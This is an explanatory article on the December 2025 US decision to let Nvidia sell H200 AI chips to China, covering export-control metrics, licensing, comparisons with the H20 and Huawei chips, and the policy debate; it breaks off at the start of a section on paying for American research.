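# The December 2025 decision to permit Nvidia H200 exports to China

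## AI chips and US export licensing before December 2025

On 8 December 2025 President Donald Trump announced that the US chipmaker Nvidia could sell its H200 AI chip, which export rules had kept out of China, to approved customers there. The US government would receive 25 percent of the revenue. By November 2026 US officials had approved the export to China of more than 879,000 AI chips from Nvidia and its competitor AMD, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). Nvidia booked $2.4 billion in sales of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October, but it told investors on 17 November that it was no longer shipping them, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

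### What an AI accelerator does

GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, describes a chip as a piece of semiconductor, generally smaller than a postage stamp, with billions of components that store, move and process data. An AI accelerator is a chip designed to do the same simple arithmetic on huge blocks of numbers at once. A laptop's central processor runs varied instructions, only a few at a time, while an accelerator has thousands of small arithmetic units that each do part of one large calculation. Nvidia's accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs), a design first used for video games that turned out to suit AI.

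The arithmetic is simple because a modern AI model is essentially a very long list of numbers called weights. To answer a question, the chip turns the text into numbers, multiplies them by weights, adds up the products and passes the totals to the next layer, which repeats the process with other weights. One multiplication plus one addition is called a multiply-accumulate, written D = A × B + C. A large model needs billions of these for every word it produces.

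Developers make a model by training it. They start with roughly random weights, run a batch of examples through the model, measure the error in its output, and adjust the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. They repeat this process for weeks or months on thousands of accelerators that must keep exchanging results. Inference is the use of the finished model, when the weights stay fixed and the chip computes an output for each user request. One answer takes a tiny fraction of the computation of a training run, but a popular service gives so many answers that inference can occupy most of its chips.

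The US controls mainly targeted training. CSET, a technology-policy center at Georgetown University, describes their aim as limiting China's access to the chips needed to train frontier models, the most capable ones. US officials feared these models would be used for weapons development, battlefield decision-making and cyberattacks. Controls designed around training can allow a chip that is mediocre at training but good at inference, and Nvidia later sold China such a chip.

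### How US officials measure a chip

The main measure is total processing performance (TPP). The formula comes from *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes export rules and decides on licenses.

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulates the chip can theoretically perform per second, in trillions. The formula multiplies this by 2 because the industry counts the multiplication and the addition as separate operations, so 2 × MacTOPS is usually the speed printed on the datasheet. Bit length is the number of binary digits in the longer of the two numbers the chip multiplies. Since a chip typically handles 8-bit numbers about twice as fast as 16-bit ones, multiplying by the bit length puts both speeds on one scale. In BIS's example,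 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers gives a TPP of 4,800 (300 × 16), and so does 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers (600 × 8).

If a chip's TPP varies with bit length, BIS uses the highest value. It disregards the higher speeds that manufacturers often advertise for "sparse" calculations, in which the chip skips zeros. CSET explains that BIS also adds up the performance of all the chips on a circuit board, so a company cannot avoid the controls by mounting several weaker chips on one board.

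A buyer could still make up for weaker chips by ordering more of them. CSET suggests that this worried officials in 2023 and that they would have liked to lower the TPP limit from 4,800 to 1,600, but the lower limit on its own would have covered discontinued data-center chips and ordinary gaming cards. So BIS added performance density, which is TPP divided by the area, in square millimeters, of the chip's advanced logic circuitry. It is a rough measure of how modern the chip is. For example, a data-center chip with a TPP of 2,000 and 800 square millimeters of this circuitry has a density of 2.5, and the 2023 rule does not cover it. If the same TPP came from 300 square millimeters, the density would be about 6.7. That is above the limit of 5.92 for chips with a TPP of 1,600 or more, so the seller would need a license.

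Neither number measures memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can move data to and from its memory, in gigabytes or terabytes per second. A later Bureau of Industry and Security rule, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), defines "total DRAM bandwidth" as all the traffic between a chip and its working memory (DRAM), whether inside the same package or outside it. The fastest accelerators use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of memory chips placed right beside the processor and joined to it by a very large number of short connections.

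Memory bandwidth limits how fast a chip can run inference, as a rough calculation shows. A model with 70 billion weights, each stored in one byte, takes up 70 gigabytes. To generate each token (a word or piece of a word) for a single user, the chip has to read essentially all the weights from memory. At 1,000 gigabytes per second, that takes 0.07 seconds, which caps output at about 14 tokens per second however high the chip's TPP is. At 4,000 gigabytes per second, the cap rises to about 57. Operators ease this limit by processing many users' requests together, so that each read of the weights serves them all. Training benefits even more from this sharing because the chip applies each weight it reads to a large batch of examples, so training depends more on raw arithmetic speed than inference does.

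### How an export license works

An export license is the government's permission to send particular goods to a particular buyer. Whether a seller needs one depends on the chip, the destination and, since 2023, where the buyer or its parent company is headquartered. The restrictions on China therefore also apply when a Chinese company buys through a subsidiary abroad.

The exporter, usually the manufacturer for these chips, applies for a license through SNAP-R, an online BIS system. The application describes the goods, the recipient and the intended use. BIS decides together with other agencies, including the State, Defense and Energy departments. They can approve the application with or without conditions, refuse it, or return it without a decision. An approval lets the seller ship up to the stated quantity, but it does not oblige anyone to buy or affect whether the destination country's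 authorities admit the goods.

How the agencies approach an application depends on the license policy in the regulations. For advanced AI chips going to China, the policy was a presumption of denial, which means the agencies refuse unless there is a strong reason to approve. In 2023, CSET illustrated this policy with Nvidia's H100, the H200's predecessor. It said the agencies would probably reject an application to export the chip to China or to a subsidiary of the Chinese company Alibaba in Saudi Arabia, but would probably approve one for a subsidiary of the French cloud company OVHcloud there.

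A presumption of denial also discourages companies from applying, since few will put effort into an application that is almost certain to be refused. When the Bureau of Industry and Security later dropped the presumption for chips of the H200's class, it estimated that it would receive about 100 more applications a year, reasoning that companies are more likely to apply when they have a chance of approval.

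Under case-by-case review, the agencies start with no presumption and judge each application on who the customer is, what it will do with the chips, and how well it can keep others from using them. In CSET's examples, a German subsidiary of the Chinese company Tencent would probably receive this kind of review. Officials may still refuse every application, but they can approve one without having to justify an exception to a presumption of denial, which gives the administration considerable discretion.

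BIS can also act more quickly by telling a company in writing that certain products now need a license, without first publishing a rule. Nvidia has received such notices more than once.

### From the first controls to November 2025

The first US restrictions on AI chip exports to China came in late August 2022, when the government told Nvidia and AMD that they would need licenses to ship certain chips there, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. On 7 October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a general rule on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, meant to slow China's military modernization and its surveillance programs. The rule covered a chip only if it had both high computing power and high interconnect bandwidth, the speed at which it exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions of its chips for China with the same computing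 power but slower interconnects.

This was legal, and BIS concluded that such chips were nearly as good for training. In October 2023 it dropped the interconnect test and required a license for any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, with a presumption of denial for China. Nvidia announced the H200 the following month. Its TPP was more than three times the limit, so the rule effectively barred its sale to China from the start.

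Nvidia then made the H20, a cut-down chip for the Chinese market. The 2023 rule had a second, less restrictive tier that began at a TPP of 2,400 for chips of moderate density, and the H20 was just below that threshold. The rule didn't limit memory bandwidth, so Nvidia could give the H20 fast memory, which made it well suited to inference despite its modest computing power.

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for AI chips. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The older restrictions on China stayed in force, and the new administration had already tightened them. On 9 April 2025 it told Nvidia that the H20 also needed a license, as did any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth,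 interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. According to Nvidia's securities filing, as quoted by TipRanks, the government's stated concern was that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia said in the filing that it would take a $5.5 billion charge, and the controls also covered AMD's comparable MI308, Fortune (2025) reported that month.

The policy lasted about three months. In July 2025 Nvidia said the administration had assured it that H20 licenses would come, and in August Trump confirmed that Nvidia and AMD would give the government 15 percent of their revenue from selling these chips in China. The arrangement was unusual, especially because the export-control statute forbids charging fees for license applications, as the law firm ArentFox Schiff notes in *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. In December, four months after confirming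 the 15 percent share, Trump asked for 25 percent.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had long argued against the controls on the ground that they would shut American companies out of China and encourage Chinese rivals, as Fortune (2025) noted in its August report on the company's results. Sales to customers with a billing address in China had by then fallen to $2.8 billion for the quarter, from $3.7 billion a year earlier. (Billing addresses are a loose guide to where chips go. Nvidia booked $10.1 billion to customers invoiced in Singapore in the same quarter and said that the products involved almost always shipped elsewhere.)

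After the United States had removed most of its barriers to H20 sales, China began to discourage purchases. On 31 July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the chip, and over the following weeks Chinese authorities pressed domestic companies to avoid it. Few orders came, and Nvidia reported H20 sales of about $50 million, out of total revenue of $57 billion, for the quarter that ended in late October 2025.

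## How the H200 compares with the H20

The H20 and the H200 are both Hopper chips, and they exchange data with neighboring chips at the same speed. The H200 has only a fifth more memory bandwidth, but it does arithmetic more than six times as fast. A company that trains models gets most of that speedup by moving from the H20 to the H200, while one that generates text for a single user at a time gains about 20 percent.

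The table also covers two Huawei chips and the B200, which is from Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell. It includes both Huawei chips because the Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading chip of 2025, is faster at arithmetic, while the newer Ascend 950DT has faster memory and links.

| Chip | Dense 16-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | TPP | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Chip-to-chip link (GB/s, both directions) |
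|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 96 | 4.0 | 900 |
| Nvidia H200 | 989 | 15,824 | 141 | 4.8 | 900 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 752 | 12,032 | 128 | 3.2 | 800 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | about 500 | about 8,000 | 144 | 4.0 | 2,000 |
| Nvidia B200 | 2,250 | 36,000 | 192 | 8.0 | 1,800 |

The H200's memory and link figures come from Nvidia, which also advertises 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second. That speed assumes sparse calculations, which BIS disregards. The dense speed is half that, as SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA H200 SXM* confirms. The figures in the H20 row come from TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024*, and those in the B200 row come from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026).

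The 910C's TPP and bandwidth come from the news explainer *How Nvidia's H200 Stacks Up Against Chinese AI Chips and Blackwell*, and its memory size comes from the research group Epoch AI. The 950DT figures come from a keynote by Huawei's Eric Xu, *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* (2025). Xu announced 1,000 trillion operations per second at 8 bits. The table's 16-bit figure is half that, on the assumption that the ratio is the same as on Nvidia's chips. Some analysts count link traffic in one direction only, which is why SemiAnalysis lists the H200's link speed as 450 gigabytes per second.

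### Total processing performance

TPP is the dense speed multiplied by the bit length:

H20: 148 × 16 = 2,368

H200: 989 × 16 = 15,824

The 8-bit speeds, 296 and 1,979, give the same results apart from rounding. The H20's total is 32 points below the 2023 rule's 2,400 threshold.

The H200 has 6.7 times the computing speed of the H20 but only 1.2 times the memory bandwidth. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* (2025) puts the difference in processing power at "over six times". The Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) puts it at "almost 6x", although the chip speeds elsewhere in that report also give a ratio of 6.7. Both organizations argued against large H200 sales. The H200 is within the limits that the Bureau of Industry and Security set in January 2026, which are a TPP below 21,000 and bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second.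 The B200 exceeds both.

### Why the task matters

A chip has to fetch numbers from memory before it can calculate with them. Its ridge point is its arithmetic speed divided by its memory bandwidth, or the number of operations it can perform in the time it takes to fetch one byte. *Think Before You Grid-Search* (Liu, 2026), a paper on running large models efficiently, gives a ridge point of about 74 operations per byte for the H20 and about 590 for the H100, using 8-bit speeds. The same division gives about 412 for the H200.

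Bandwidth limits the speed of a task that needs fewer operations per byte than the ridge point, and the arithmetic units sit idle part of the time. Above the ridge point, the limit is how fast the chip can do arithmetic.

Generating text for one user is an extreme case of the first kind of task. It takes only two operations per byte when each weight is one byte, far below the ridge point of either chip, so most of the H200's extra arithmetic capacity goes unused. In training, large batches can raise the count to thousands of operations per byte, and the H200 then benefits from its full sixfold advantage in arithmetic.

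### A training run on each chip

Suppose a developer has 10,000 chips and needs 5 × 10²⁵ operations of 16-bit arithmetic to train a model. Chips in a large cluster spend part of their time waiting for data from one another, so assume they average 40 percent of their peak speed. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* sets a target of more than 40 percent.

A cluster of 10,000 H200s, each with a peak speed of 989 × 10¹² operations per second, performs 3.96 × 10¹⁸ operations per second at 40% utilization. At that rate, a run of about 5 × 10²⁵ operations takes 1.26 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 146 days.

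A cluster of 10,000 H20s, each with a peak speed of 148 × 10¹² operations per second and running at 40% utilization, performs 5.92 × 10¹⁷ operations per second. At that rate, a training run of about 5 × 10²⁵ operations takes 8.45 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 977 days.

A training run of almost five months is practical, but one of two years and eight months is not, because competitors would release several better models before it finished. The developer could still finish in 146 days with about 67,000 H20s. An H20 draws up to 400 watts, according to Tom's Hardware's *New Nvidia AI GPUs designed to get around US export bans*, and an H200 up to 700. The chips alone would therefore need about 27 megawatts, compared with 7 for the H200s.

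Assuming 40 percent utilization for both chips probably underestimates the H20 a little. Its links are as fast as the H200's but its arithmetic is much slower, so it should spend less of its time waiting for data. At 60 percent utilization, the H20 run would take about 652 days, still more than four times as long as the H200 run at 40 percent.

Cluster size, however, favors the H200. A cluster of 67,000 H20s needs far more switches and cables than one of 10,000 H200s, and more of its parts will fail during the run. The Institute for Progress attributes 19 percent of the cost of frontier training clusters to the network between servers, and assumes that this cost grows roughly in line with the number of chips. Training in 8-bit arithmetic would at best halve the training time on both chips, leaving the ratio unchanged.

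### Generating text on each chip

For the 70-gigabyte model in the earlier bandwidth example, each chip's bandwidth divided by 70 gigabytes gives the ceiling on inference speed for a single user.

H200: 4,800 ÷ 70 = about 69 tokens per second

H20: 4,000 ÷ 70 = about 57 tokens per second

Both chips generate text faster than people read. The H100, which the United States barred from China, generates only about 48 tokens per second by the same calculation, because its bandwidth is lower, at 3.35 terabytes per second. When the H20's specifications emerged in 2023, *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2023) reported that one of Nvidia's new chips for China was over 20 percent faster than the H100 at inference. The difference in bandwidth alone accounts for nearly all of that advantage.

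These figures are upper limits that real systems don't reach. Liu measured memory bandwidth at 81 percent of the advertised rate on a cluster of H20s, which would lower the figure of 57 to about 46.

The bigger omission is batching, where one read of the weights serves many users. Each extra user adds two operations per byte. On this simple count, the H20 reaches its ridge point at about 37 users, when it produces about 2,100 tokens per second in total. Adding more users slows everyone down without raising that total. The H200 reaches its ridge point at about 206 users and 14,100 tokens per second. For a busy service, the H200's advantage could in principle approach 6.7 times, as in training.

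Memory usually limits how many requests a chip can process at once. Besides the model, the chip stores a record of each conversation, called the key-value cache, which it must read again for every new token and can't share between users. After loading the 70-gigabyte model, an H20 has 26 gigabytes left for these records and an H200 has 71. In Nvidia's own tests, the H200 ran Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, 1.9 times as fast as the H100 did. The two chips have the same arithmetic speed, and the H200 has only 1.4 times the bandwidth, but its larger memory let Nvidia process 32 requests at a time instead of 8.

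The comparison also depends on the type of model. DeepSeek's large models use a mixture of experts, a design that divides most of the weights into groups ("experts") and sends each token through only a few of them. Liu analyzed one such model, with 671 billion weights, running on 16 H20s. In each layer a token uses 8 of 256 experts, but different tokens use different ones, so a batch of 64 requests uses about 87 percent of them. The chips therefore have to read nearly all the weights but do little arithmetic with each. Liu calculates about 11 operations per byte, well below the H20's 74, so even with 64 simultaneous requests the H20's slow arithmetic does not limit its speed. This is close to the best case for the H20, but it is realistic, since a production cluster runs this model on H20s.

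The H20 does much worse at prefill, the stage in which the chip processes the user's prompt before it writes anything. Prefill resembles training because the chip can process all the prompt's tokens in parallel. For a 10,000-token prompt and the same 70-billion-weight model, prefill needs 1.4 × 10¹⁵ operations, at two operations per weight per token. At full 8-bit speed, that takes about 0.7 seconds on an H200 and 4.7 on an H20. Writing a 500-token answer then takes at least 7.3 seconds on the H200 and 8.8 on the H20. The whole request takes about 8 seconds on the H200 and 13.5 on the H20, or 1.7 times as long.

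Longer prompts widen the gap, and Xu observed in 2025 that AI agents were making prompts longer. Operators can reduce the problem by giving the arithmetic-heavy work to other chips. *AFD-Ledger* (2026) modeled a fixed budget spent either on H20s alone or on H20s combined with the L40S, another Nvidia chip, which took over the layers with the most arithmetic. The combination raised estimated output from 66,100 tokens per second to 96,700. Spending the whole budget on L40S chips raised it further, to 156,300, so the result depends heavily on prices.

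Software hardly affects the comparison between the H20 and the H200, because both run Nvidia's. It matters much more in the comparison with Huawei.

### The H200 in Nvidia's own range

By late 2026 the H200 was well behind Nvidia's best chips. The B200, from the Blackwell generation, has 2.3 times the H200's arithmetic speed at the same bit length and 1.7 times its memory bandwidth. Epoch AI lists the next generation, Rubin, for the second half of 2026, with memory bandwidth of 22 terabytes per second, more than four times the H200's.

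The gap looks larger when the H200 is compared by TPP with the B300, the top Blackwell chip. The B300 can perform 13,500 trillion 4-bit operations per second, according to SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*, which gives it a TPP of 54,000, or 3.4 times the H200's. Hopper chips like the H200 don't support 4-bit arithmetic. The Institute for Progress argues that this comparison overstates Blackwell's lead, because developers were still mostly using 8-bit or 16-bit arithmetic in December 2025, and at 8 bits the B300 is no faster than the B200. It also expected 4-bit work to spread during 2026, which would increase Blackwell's advantage over the H200.

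The gap between the H200 and the B300 is smaller when price is taken into account. The Institute for Progress estimated that the H200 delivers about 70 percent as much 8-bit arithmetic per dollar as the B300 and about the same memory bandwidth per dollar. It concluded that a training cluster of H200s would cost around 50 percent more than an equally powerful cluster of B300s.

Nvidia's marketing credits Blackwell with 30 times the H200's inference performance. The Institute for Progress attributes a factor of 2 to running Blackwell at 4-bit precision and the H200 at 8-bit. It attributes another factor of 3.5 to networking, since Nvidia links 72 Blackwell chips in one rack but only eight H200s in one server. It also adjusts by a factor of 2.5 for Blackwell's higher price. Dividing 30 by all three factors leaves Blackwell with an advantage of about 1.7 times.

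The networking step is the weakest because it assumes that buyers could link H200s in much larger groups than Nvidia currently offers. Industry experts told the institute that, without that assumption, Blackwell would be 2.5 to 5 times as cost-effective for typical large mixture-of-experts models. Chinese companies would often want the chips for such models, so the higher range is probably the better guide.

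### What Chinese buyers still value

Chinese companies can't legally import Blackwell chips, so they compare the H200 with what Huawei sells. On paper, the H200 has 32 percent more arithmetic speed and 50 percent more memory bandwidth than Huawei's 910C, which has five times the arithmetic speed of the H20. The H20 gave Chinese companies fast memory and familiar software, but they could get more computing speed from a domestic chip. The H200 is better than the 910C in all three respects. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Acceleration or Autonomy?* cites a report in the Chinese newspaper *Securities Times* that the H100 and H200 are still better suited to training-heavy work.

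In practice, the 910C trails the H100 by more than the specifications suggest. It has 76 percent of the H100's arithmetic speed, but DeepSeek's researchers concluded that it performs 60 percent as well, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Basic multiplication seems to work well enough, since *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) reports 77 to 83 percent of peak speed on large 8-bit matrix multiplications. More of the loss probably comes from the software and from moving data between chips.

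Most developers write code for AI chips with the tools and libraries in CUDA, Nvidia's software platform. Huawei's equivalent for its Ascend chips is CANN. A company that already has Nvidia chips can add H200s and keep most of its code, but to move to Ascend it would have to adapt the code and debug it again. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips but went back to Nvidia after Huawei's engineers failed to get a training run to finish. Epoch judges CANN to be years behind CUDA and says Chinese labs still choose Nvidia hardware when they can get it. CANN could improve quickly, though, because the shortage of Nvidia chips gives those labs a strong reason to help fix it.

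Huawei compensates for weaker chips by linking more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 910Cs in one system, and the planned Atlas 950 SuperPoD would join up to 8,192 950DTs. Bloomberg's *Trump's Nvidia H200 Reprieve Spurred by Huawei's AI Gains* (2025) reports that one reason for Trump's decision was the claim that Huawei already matches the H200. That claim is about whole systems like these and is false for single chips.

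The first cluster built with the 950DT began operating in November 2026, according to ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026). The 950DT is slower than the H200 in arithmetic and memory bandwidth, and Epoch assumes the units shipping in 2026 have 96 gigabytes of memory instead of 144.

Huawei's Ascend 960 could catch up with the H200. In 2025 Huawei planned to release it in the fourth quarter of 2027, which both the Institute for Progress and the Council on Foreign Relations took as the earliest date a Chinese chip could match the H200. Huawei has since moved the first version, the 960DT, forward to the first quarter of 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026) lists it with 288 gigabytes of memory and 9.6 terabytes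 per second of bandwidth, both twice the H200's. If it also keeps the 8-bit speed that Xu announced for the 960, its TPP will be about 16,000, just above the H200's.

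## The announcement of 8 December 2025 and the arguments over it

Nvidia had first hoped to sell China a newer chip than the H200. In autumn 2025 it was developing the B30A, a Blackwell chip for the Chinese market with roughly half the performance of the B300. On 29 October, Trump called Blackwell "super-duper" and said he might raise it with Chinese President Xi Jinping, whom he met in South Korea the next day. After the meeting he told reporters that they had discussed semiconductors but not Blackwell, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Despite expectations, Trump did not discuss Nvidia’s Blackwell chip with Xi* (2025). Trump said China would discuss purchases with Nvidia directly, with the United States as "the arbitrator or the referee".

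Trump's advisers had argued against Blackwell sales. According to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint, the opponents included Secretary of State Marco Rubio, Trade Representative Jamieson Greer and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, and Trump left the chip out of the talks because his advisers were nearly unanimous.

The H200 then became the fallback. By 21 November officials were in early discussions about it, and three days later Lutnick said Trump was hearing from many advisers and would decide himself, as Bloomberg's *Trump Weighing Advanced Nvidia Chip Sales to China, Lutnick Says* (2025) reports. Huang kept lobbying. Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia CEO Reportedly Spoke to Trump* reports that Lutnick later told CNBC that Huang and Trump had discussed the exports "more than a dozen times".

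On 3 December Huang met Trump and then Republican members of the Senate Banking Committee. He told reporters that Nvidia could not "degrade the chips" it sold to China, because buyers there would no longer accept them, as Brown reported in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang meets behind closed doors with Trump, then Republican senators* (2025). This was an argument for allowing sales of the H200, which Nvidia sold unmodified in other countries, rather than another cut-down chip like the H20.

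Officials considered everything from exporting no AI chips to allowing unlimited exports that would flood the Chinese market and overwhelm Huawei, a person familiar with the deliberations told Bloomberg. They settled on the H200 as a compromise. Another person told Reuters, in a story carried by The Standard, that officials saw it as a middle course between selling Blackwell chips and selling nothing, and that they believed selling nothing would help Huawei. Albergotti reported in *Trump says Nvidia can sell powerful H200 AI chips to China* (2025) that some in the White House also thought the export controls had largely failed, since DeepSeek and Alibaba had built world-class models anyway. They hoped the H200, unlike the H20, was good enough for Beijing to allow its import.

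Diplomacy probably mattered too. Under a truce agreed in October, China had suspended its broadest export controls on rare earths, minerals that many US factories depend on. The United States had in turn paused a rule that extended technology restrictions to more Chinese companies. According to Transport Topics' *Nvidia Wins Approval to Sell H200 Chips to China*, the two governments were still working out the details of the rare-earth licenses in December, which gave Trump a reason to keep Xi cooperative. Ryan Hass, a former US diplomat at the Brookings Institution, told the outlet that the decision was "unconscionable" for anyone who measures national power by AI superiority. He thought Trump was more interested in business opportunities and avoiding conflict with China.

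### The post on Truth Social

Trump announced the decision on Truth Social, his social network, at 4:29 p.m. Washington time on 8 December. *Donald J. Trump Truth Social Post 04:29 PM EST 12/08/25* (TrumpDailyPosts, 2025) reproduces the text. Trump wrote that he had told Xi that the United States would let Nvidia ship H200s to "approved customers in China, and other Countries", under conditions that allowed for "continued strong National Security", and that Xi had "responded positively".

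Trump wrote that "$25% will be paid to the United States of America", and a White House official confirmed to Reuters that he meant 25 percent. Trump added that the Commerce Department was still settling the details and that AMD, Intel and other American companies would get the same terms. He said Nvidia's American customers were already moving to Blackwell and would soon have Rubin, "neither of which are part of this deal". He also accused the Biden administration of making companies spend billions on "degraded" products that nobody wanted.

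In his post, Trump did not say how many chips could be exported, who counted as an approved customer or what the security conditions were. The post is the only evidence of Xi's reaction. Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, said only that the two countries should seek mutual benefit through cooperation. The post did not itself authorize any shipments, because exporters still needed US licenses and their customers needed import approval from Chinese authorities.

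### Did Huawei already offer an equivalent?

According to Bloomberg's source, Trump concluded that H200 sales carried a lower security risk because Huawei already offered comparable systems. Officials had looked mainly at Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 and found that it performed as well as Nvidia's NVL72, a rack of 72 Blackwell chips. Tom's Hardware's *White House U-turn on Nvidia H200 AI accelerator exports* also reports this finding.

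Multiplying each chip's figures by the number of chips gives a system's theoretical totals. The NVL72 uses a slightly faster version of the B200, which performs 2,500 trillion dense 16-bit operations per second.

| System | Chips | Dense 16-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | Memory (TB) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | 384 | 289,000 | 49 | 1,229 |
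| Nvidia GB200 NVL72 | 72 | 180,000 | 14 | 576 |
| Nvidia H200 server | 8 | 7,900 | 1.1 | 38 |

On paper, officials were right about the system, and even cautious. The CloudMatrix has 1.6 times the NVL72's arithmetic speed and about twice its memory bandwidth. In arithmetic, it equals about 292 H200s, or 37 servers. If DeepSeek's finding that a 910C does 60 percent of the work of an H100 holds for whole systems, the CloudMatrix would still equal about 230 H200s.

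The House Select Committee on China (2025) countered in a letter to Lutnick that Huawei needs more than five times as many chips per system and cannot make enough of them. The letter quoted SemiAnalysis: "China has no power constraints, just silicon constraints."

Estimates of Huawei's output in 2025 differ more than threefold. The US Commerce Department put China's production at 200,000 AI chips, while people familiar with Huawei's plans expected 300,000 to 400,000, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* cites projections of 700,000 or more. Huang said Nvidia would make four to five million chips that year, most of them faster than anything Huawei sold.

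Much of the uncertainty comes from the nearly three million Ascend dies (the bare pieces of silicon inside chips) that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made for Huawei in 2023 and 2024. Huawei obtained them through other companies, in breach of US controls. A die is of little use without high-bandwidth memory, and the United States restricted exports of that memory to China in December 2024. SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei could produce up to 1.5 million dies in 2025 but would finish only 200,000 to 300,000 chips because it lacked memory.

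Huawei was reportedly preparing to make 600,000 910C chips in 2026, but US officials concluded that it could make "a few million". In arithmetic speed, 600,000 910Cs equal about 456,000 H200s, and three million equal about 2.3 million H200s. At the higher output, Huawei could have supplied much of what Chinese companies wanted from Nvidia.

The Council on Foreign Relations compared Huawei's and Nvidia's chip production in two scenarios. In the middle scenario, Huawei makes 400,000 chips in 2025, one million in 2026 and two million in 2027. The aggressive scenario doubles each figure. In both, Nvidia makes 4.5 million chips in 2025 and increases its output by 50 percent a year. The council multiplied each chip's total processing performance (TPP) by the number produced and found that, even in the aggressive scenario, Huawei would make about 5 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2025,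 4 percent in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Through 2027, Huawei's 910Cs would fill fewer than 5,000 CloudMatrix systems and its 950s about 600 of the larger SuperPoDs, while Nvidia would make almost 300,000 racks.

Huawei's earlier release date for the Ascend 960 does little to close a gap of this size. The officials reached a defensible conclusion when they compared Huawei's best system with Nvidia's, but a country's AI companies need many such systems, and the evidence that Huawei could supply them was much weaker.

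### Keeping Chinese developers on American technology

Huang's main argument to Trump was that software developers in China who got used to Chinese chips would build up skills and tools that could eventually challenge the United States, while those working on Nvidia's CUDA would stay partly dependent on it. Lutnick had put this more bluntly on CNBC in July 2025, saying the aim was to sell China enough to get its developers "addicted to the American technology stack". Fortune (2025) also quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who did not want Huawei to build "a digital Belt and Road", a reference to China's program of infrastructure projects abroad.

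David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser and a venture capitalist, argued that selling China "lagging" chips would reduce Huawei's market share and revenue without giving away the best technology. ITIF's *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025), from a Washington think tank that studies technology policy, supports this reasoning and concludes that the American ban had been achieving "exactly what China wanted". The best evidence for this is that Huawei no longer had to compete with the H20 once Beijing told companies to stop buying it.

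The argument depends on each Nvidia chip sold in China displacing a Chinese one. The Institute for Progress disputes this, arguing that Chinese manufacturers could not meet domestic demand, so companies would buy everything Huawei made and H200s as well. It adds that Beijing could guarantee demand for Huawei's chips by requiring state bodies and operators of critical infrastructure to buy Chinese chips. The institute cites a SemiAnalysis forecast that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, would make 2.75 times as many dies for Huawei's Ascend chips in the last quarter of 2026 as in the first. It sees little chance that American sales would make China scale back this expansion.

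The institute concedes that a complete ban could lead Beijing to send Huawei's scarce chips to DeepSeek and other expert laboratories, which would improve Huawei's CANN software faster than ordinary state customers could. But it argues that this was already happening, since the authorities had made DeepSeek work with Huawei while the company still owned Nvidia chips, and that better software would not help much without more chips to run it on.

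A buyer who expects to lose access may not become dependent at all. One Chinese commentator wrote after the announcement that the United States could authorize the H200 today "only to ban them again tomorrow". Zongyuan Zoe Liu, a China specialist, argues in *The Consequences of Exporting Nvidia's H200 Chips to China*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, that Beijing buys foreign technology to learn from it and later replace it. She adds that imposing and then relaxing controls pushed China toward self-reliance and taught it that Washington backs down under pressure.

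By 12 December, four days after the announcement, Sacks had doubts. He said that China was "rejecting our chips" because it had understood the plan to weaken Huawei, according to Transport Topics' *China Turns Away Nvidia H200 Despite US Export Approval*. Bloomberg reported the same day that Beijing was considering up to $70 billion in support for its chip industry. If Sacks was right about Beijing's reasoning, American officials had weakened their own policy by explaining it on television.

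Huang was still making the argument in April 2026, when he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country" (Technopolis News, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026). The software argument is still a plausible account of how developers behave. But to work as a policy, it needed steady sales over several years, and neither government assured buyers of that.

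### Paying for American research

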